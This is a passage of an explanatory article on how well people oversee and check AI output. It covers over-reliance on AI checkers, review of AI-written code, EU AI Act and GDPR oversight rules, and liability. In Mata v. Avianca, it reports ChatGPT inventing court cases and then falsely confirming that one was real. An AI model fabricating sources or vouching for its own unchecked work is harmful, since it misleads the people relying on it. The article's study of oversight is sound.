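| People without help | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI checker, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
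| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | about 85% |

The last figure is an inference from the totals, and assumes that people decided the same 280 sentences.

Jain and colleagues then tested ten versions of assistance, each with different participants. When people saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy improved where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong, probably because they had to reach their own conclusion instead of adopting the AI's.

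Over-reliance is hard to unlearn because copying the AI usually works. Someone who copied its verdict on every sentence would have been right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the ones a team would want a person to check, copying would have lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 60.5%.

The best form of help also changed as participants became more practised. Even the evidence stopped making them more accurate, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. If a team tests its review screen on new staff, the results may therefore not hold once those staff have experience.

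These participants weren't specialists, and they judged single sentences. Evidence on code is thinner. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people read four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers inserted faults into human-written code and, for some reviewers only, labelled certain passages as written by a language model. The label made people spend more time but didn't change how they scrutinized the code. That is mildly reassuring, but a model's approval invites trust rather than the suspicion that comes with naming a model as the author.

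Reviewers also say they check AI-written code differently. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 70.9% said they would ask for clarification of complicated logic in a colleague's pull request, but only 50.0% would do so when AI had written it. The likely reason is that the person who prompted the model can't always explain its choices. Some respondents instead asked an agent to explain the logic, split the change into smaller parts or refused it until a person could explain it. A survey can't show whether this catches more faults or fewer.

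A required sign-off doesn't guarantee that people check what they approve. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for literature reviews that stops at fixed points for a researcher's approval. It notes that researchers have rarely studied whether users of such tools trust output they haven't checked. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* lists as an open question whether peer reviewers who get AI help catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

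Even a careful person can check only what they can see. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a whole task. The bugs lay in the program's logic and internal state, and different bugs could produce the same visible result, so the feedback couldn't locate them. A person who approves the refund code after watching one successful refund on screen can miss bugs for the same reason.

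*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists the ways a human check can be ineffective. The person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder addresses none of these. Research that the book cites found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when explanations made the answers easier to check. For the refund code, a reviewer could get a table of twenty returned orders with the old and new refund for each, and go straight to the rows that differ.

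Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance. According to research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough*, users like this step less than an easier interface. A team that chooses its tools by staff satisfaction may therefore drop it.

Auditing also gets harder as checkers improve, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Lijo notes that his experiment on model reviewers couldn't test this effect. If a checker removes most faults, the people who reread an audit sample will find almost nothing for weeks, and may miss a fault when one appears. A team can mix in some work with known faults to keep auditors in practice and measure how many faults they miss.

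### The case for giving people less to read

The opposing view is that people check badly because they have too much routine work to check. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) argues that AI will take over the tedious parts of peer review, such as verifying references, and leave people to judge whether the research matters. It asks whether a paper would still need several reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert judged significance and fairness. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) recommends a similar division for software, in which whoever writes a change supplies tests and other evidence that it works, and reviewers concentrate on risk, intent and accountability.

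The experiment by Jain and colleagues supports part of this view. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their ratings helped where the AI was unsure, so sending them only those cases gave a better result than people or the AI achieved alone. Participants rated about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. With only 280 sentences to rate instead of 1,918, they could spend about 16 minutes on each in the same total time.

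However, the experiment didn't test whether people would use those 16 minutes well. The 71.3% comes from participants who rated sentences of every kind at the normal pace, so it reflects a better choice of cases rather than better attention. It is still an assumption that people concentrate harder on the rest when they are spared routine reading.

Teams may also use the time for something else. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on a much smaller share of pull requests as output grew. A team that wants the benefit would have to reserve the time, for example by giving each reviewer a few high-risk changes a day and an hour for each one. It would also need a checker that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The checker in Jain and colleagues' study met this condition, as its accuracy fell to 60.5% on the cases where it was least confident. If a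 checker is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, its confidence can't be used to choose which cases people should review.

People who stop doing routine reviews also lose familiarity with what normal work looks like. Someone who never reads ordinary refund code may not recognize an unusual change. Occasional routine reviews, chosen at random, would preserve some of that familiarity and could also serve as an audit.

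### What European law requires of a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

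A model checker can't satisfy Article 14 alone, because it isn't a natural person, but it can help an organization comply. If an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, a second model could flag rankings that seem to depend on an applicant's age and show the evidence to a recruiter. This makes the oversight more effective if the recruiter understands the warning and can change the ranking. Adding a checker doesn't fix the oversight when a recruiter has to process 400 applicants a day and nobody ever overrules the system.

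Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and a model can't count as one of them.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry.

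Article 14 doesn't cover most uses of AI models to check software. For example, a tool that reviews code for an online shop isn't on the high-risk list. Even for the employer's ranking system, the article concerns oversight while the system ranks applicants, and doesn't by itself require a person to read each change to the code. A company could therefore let models review most of its code and still need people to oversee what the code does.

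Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

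Adding a model checker doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If one model refuses a loan and another confirms the refusal, the decision is still solely automated. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

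The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning might apply to a checker's verdict that bank staff nearly always follow. Evidence that people defer to verdicts therefore matters legally as well as practically, and a bank would want records of what its staff looked at and how often they disagreed with the model.

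Article 22 still allows model checkers. A bank that lawfully automates loan decisions can use one to catch errors before customers hear the result, which should reduce complaints. But when a customer asks for human intervention, another model review doesn't fulfil the request.

### Who answers for the result?

Responsibility can stay with a person even when a machine does the work, as it does for lawyers. In US federal courts, a lawyer has to sign each filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who present a filing certify that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The rule doesn't prescribe how to make the inquiry. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the AI tool and the task. But a lawyer who relies on a tool remains responsible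 for what it missed.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer had relied on ChatGPT to check its own work without access to outside evidence. A search in a legal database would have shown that the case didn't exist.

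The problem has since reached much larger firms. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion piece by a user of Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, cites filings by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases. The episode shows that prestige and a duty to check aren't enough to prevent such errors. The piece goes further and treats it as conclusive proof that human review can't catch AI errors, but one failure can't show that, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers at such firms have caught.

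It also matters which part of the duty failed. A program can quickly and consistently check whether a case exists in a database, but a lawyer has to read the relevant passages to judge whether the case supports the argument. A sensible firm would automate the lookup and refuse to file anything that fails it, so that lawyers could spend their time on what the cases mean. The opposing case recommends the same division of labour for peer review.

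The objection in Futurium is stronger when it concerns people signing off on work they have no time to check. Futurium gives the example of a radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings in a shift. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 29 seconds for each. The signature transfers legal liability to a radiologist who hasn't really reviewed the scans. Employers and software vendors then have a person to blame, but patients get no additional protection.

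Liability can also improve checking if it falls on whoever decides how much checking to do. In the earlier payment example, dropping human review saved the firm money only because its customers bore most of the damage. If the firm has to compensate them in full, dropping review loses money, so the firm has a reason to pay for whichever check works best, human or model. Putting the liability on an individual reviewer who can't refuse the workload doesn't give the firm that incentive.

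The LeadDev survey found that software teams don't agree on who should be responsible for a change that only agents have written and reviewed. For the refund code, the shop could make one person responsible before the merge, give them the test results and the list of changed refunds, and let them stop the release. If that person has too many changes to look at each list, the shop needs to name more people or merge fewer changes.
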